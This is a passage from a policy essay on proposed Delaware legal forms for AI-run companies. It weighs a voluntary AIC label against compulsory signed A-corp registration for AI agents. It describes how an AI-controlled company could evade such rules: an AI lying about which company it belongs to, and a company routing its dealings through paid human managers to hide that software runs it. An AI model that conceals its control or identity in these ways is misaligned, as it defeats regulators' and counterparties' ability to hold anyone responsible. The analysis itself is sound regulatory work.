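The draft adds new chapters to Delaware's code and leaves the existing LLC statute unchanged. Anyone who can put software in charge of an LLC today could still do so if the bill passed, without applying to a committee, setting aside capital or using a special name.

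An AIC would suit a founder who is open about the company's AI and worried about liability for it. Even that founder might hesitate, because an ordinary LLC already protects its owner from most of the company's debts and doesn't require the owner to keep adding capital. A founder who wants the company to pass for human-run has good reason to avoid the form, as does anyone who wants to sell to individuals or stay in business for more than two years.

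The people who registered would therefore mostly be those with the least to hide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has 1,000 storage companies, of which 900 are human-run, 95 are AI-run and 5 are AI-controlled. If 30 of the AI-run companies become AICs, customers can recognize those 30. The other 970 companies have no label, and they still include the 5 that no human controls. The chance that an unlabeled company is AI-controlled has risen from 0.50 percent to 0.52 percent. The label would do some harm if customers took its absence as a sign that a human was in charge.

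Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because people would ignore it. The same people could ignore a voluntary legal form even more easily, because that would break no law.

Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary legal form would not be enough. Some businesses would refuse to deal with an AI that had no A-corp behind it, because they would want someone to sue. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle could not have checked for an A-corp beforehand. An AI can also lie about which company it belongs to, a money launderer may prefer a partner with no identity, and an ordinary business may choose not to check closely because doing so costs money.

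They would therefore eventually require any AI agent that takes economically significant actions to act through a registered A-corp, and require businesses dealing with it to check its signature. Businesses that didn't check might share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents could lose access to the financial system. A milder version would cover only fields such as finance, health care and driving.

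Such a rule would seriously hamper an AI-controlled company that did business directly through software, because honest suppliers' computers would reject its unsigned orders. This includes the online companies that hold their money in bitcoin and are hardest for the state to reach. The rule would also clarify the law by making it illegal in itself to operate without registration. If an employee revealed that a program ran Northfield, the state would no longer need to find a false statement on a form.

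But the proposal imposes no new checks on humans acting for themselves, and would be hard to apply to a human acting for a company. When Owen Price, Northfield's general manager, phones a supplier or signs a lease, the other side sees a person and has no digital signature to check. Northfield could route its important dealings through people like him, the method of concealment LoPucki described in 2018. It would have to pay and trust those people, and its dealings would be somewhat slower. A network of a thousand copied companies would need a great many such people.

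A compulsory form would also cover the many human-run firms that now use AI agents to buy, sell and answer customers, so valid signatures would be very common. A supplier could learn from the signature that software had placed the order and that someone on a register owned the company, but not whether that owner could still overrule the software. The state would have to test that, for example by asking the owner to switch the AI agent off for an hour while an inspector watched.
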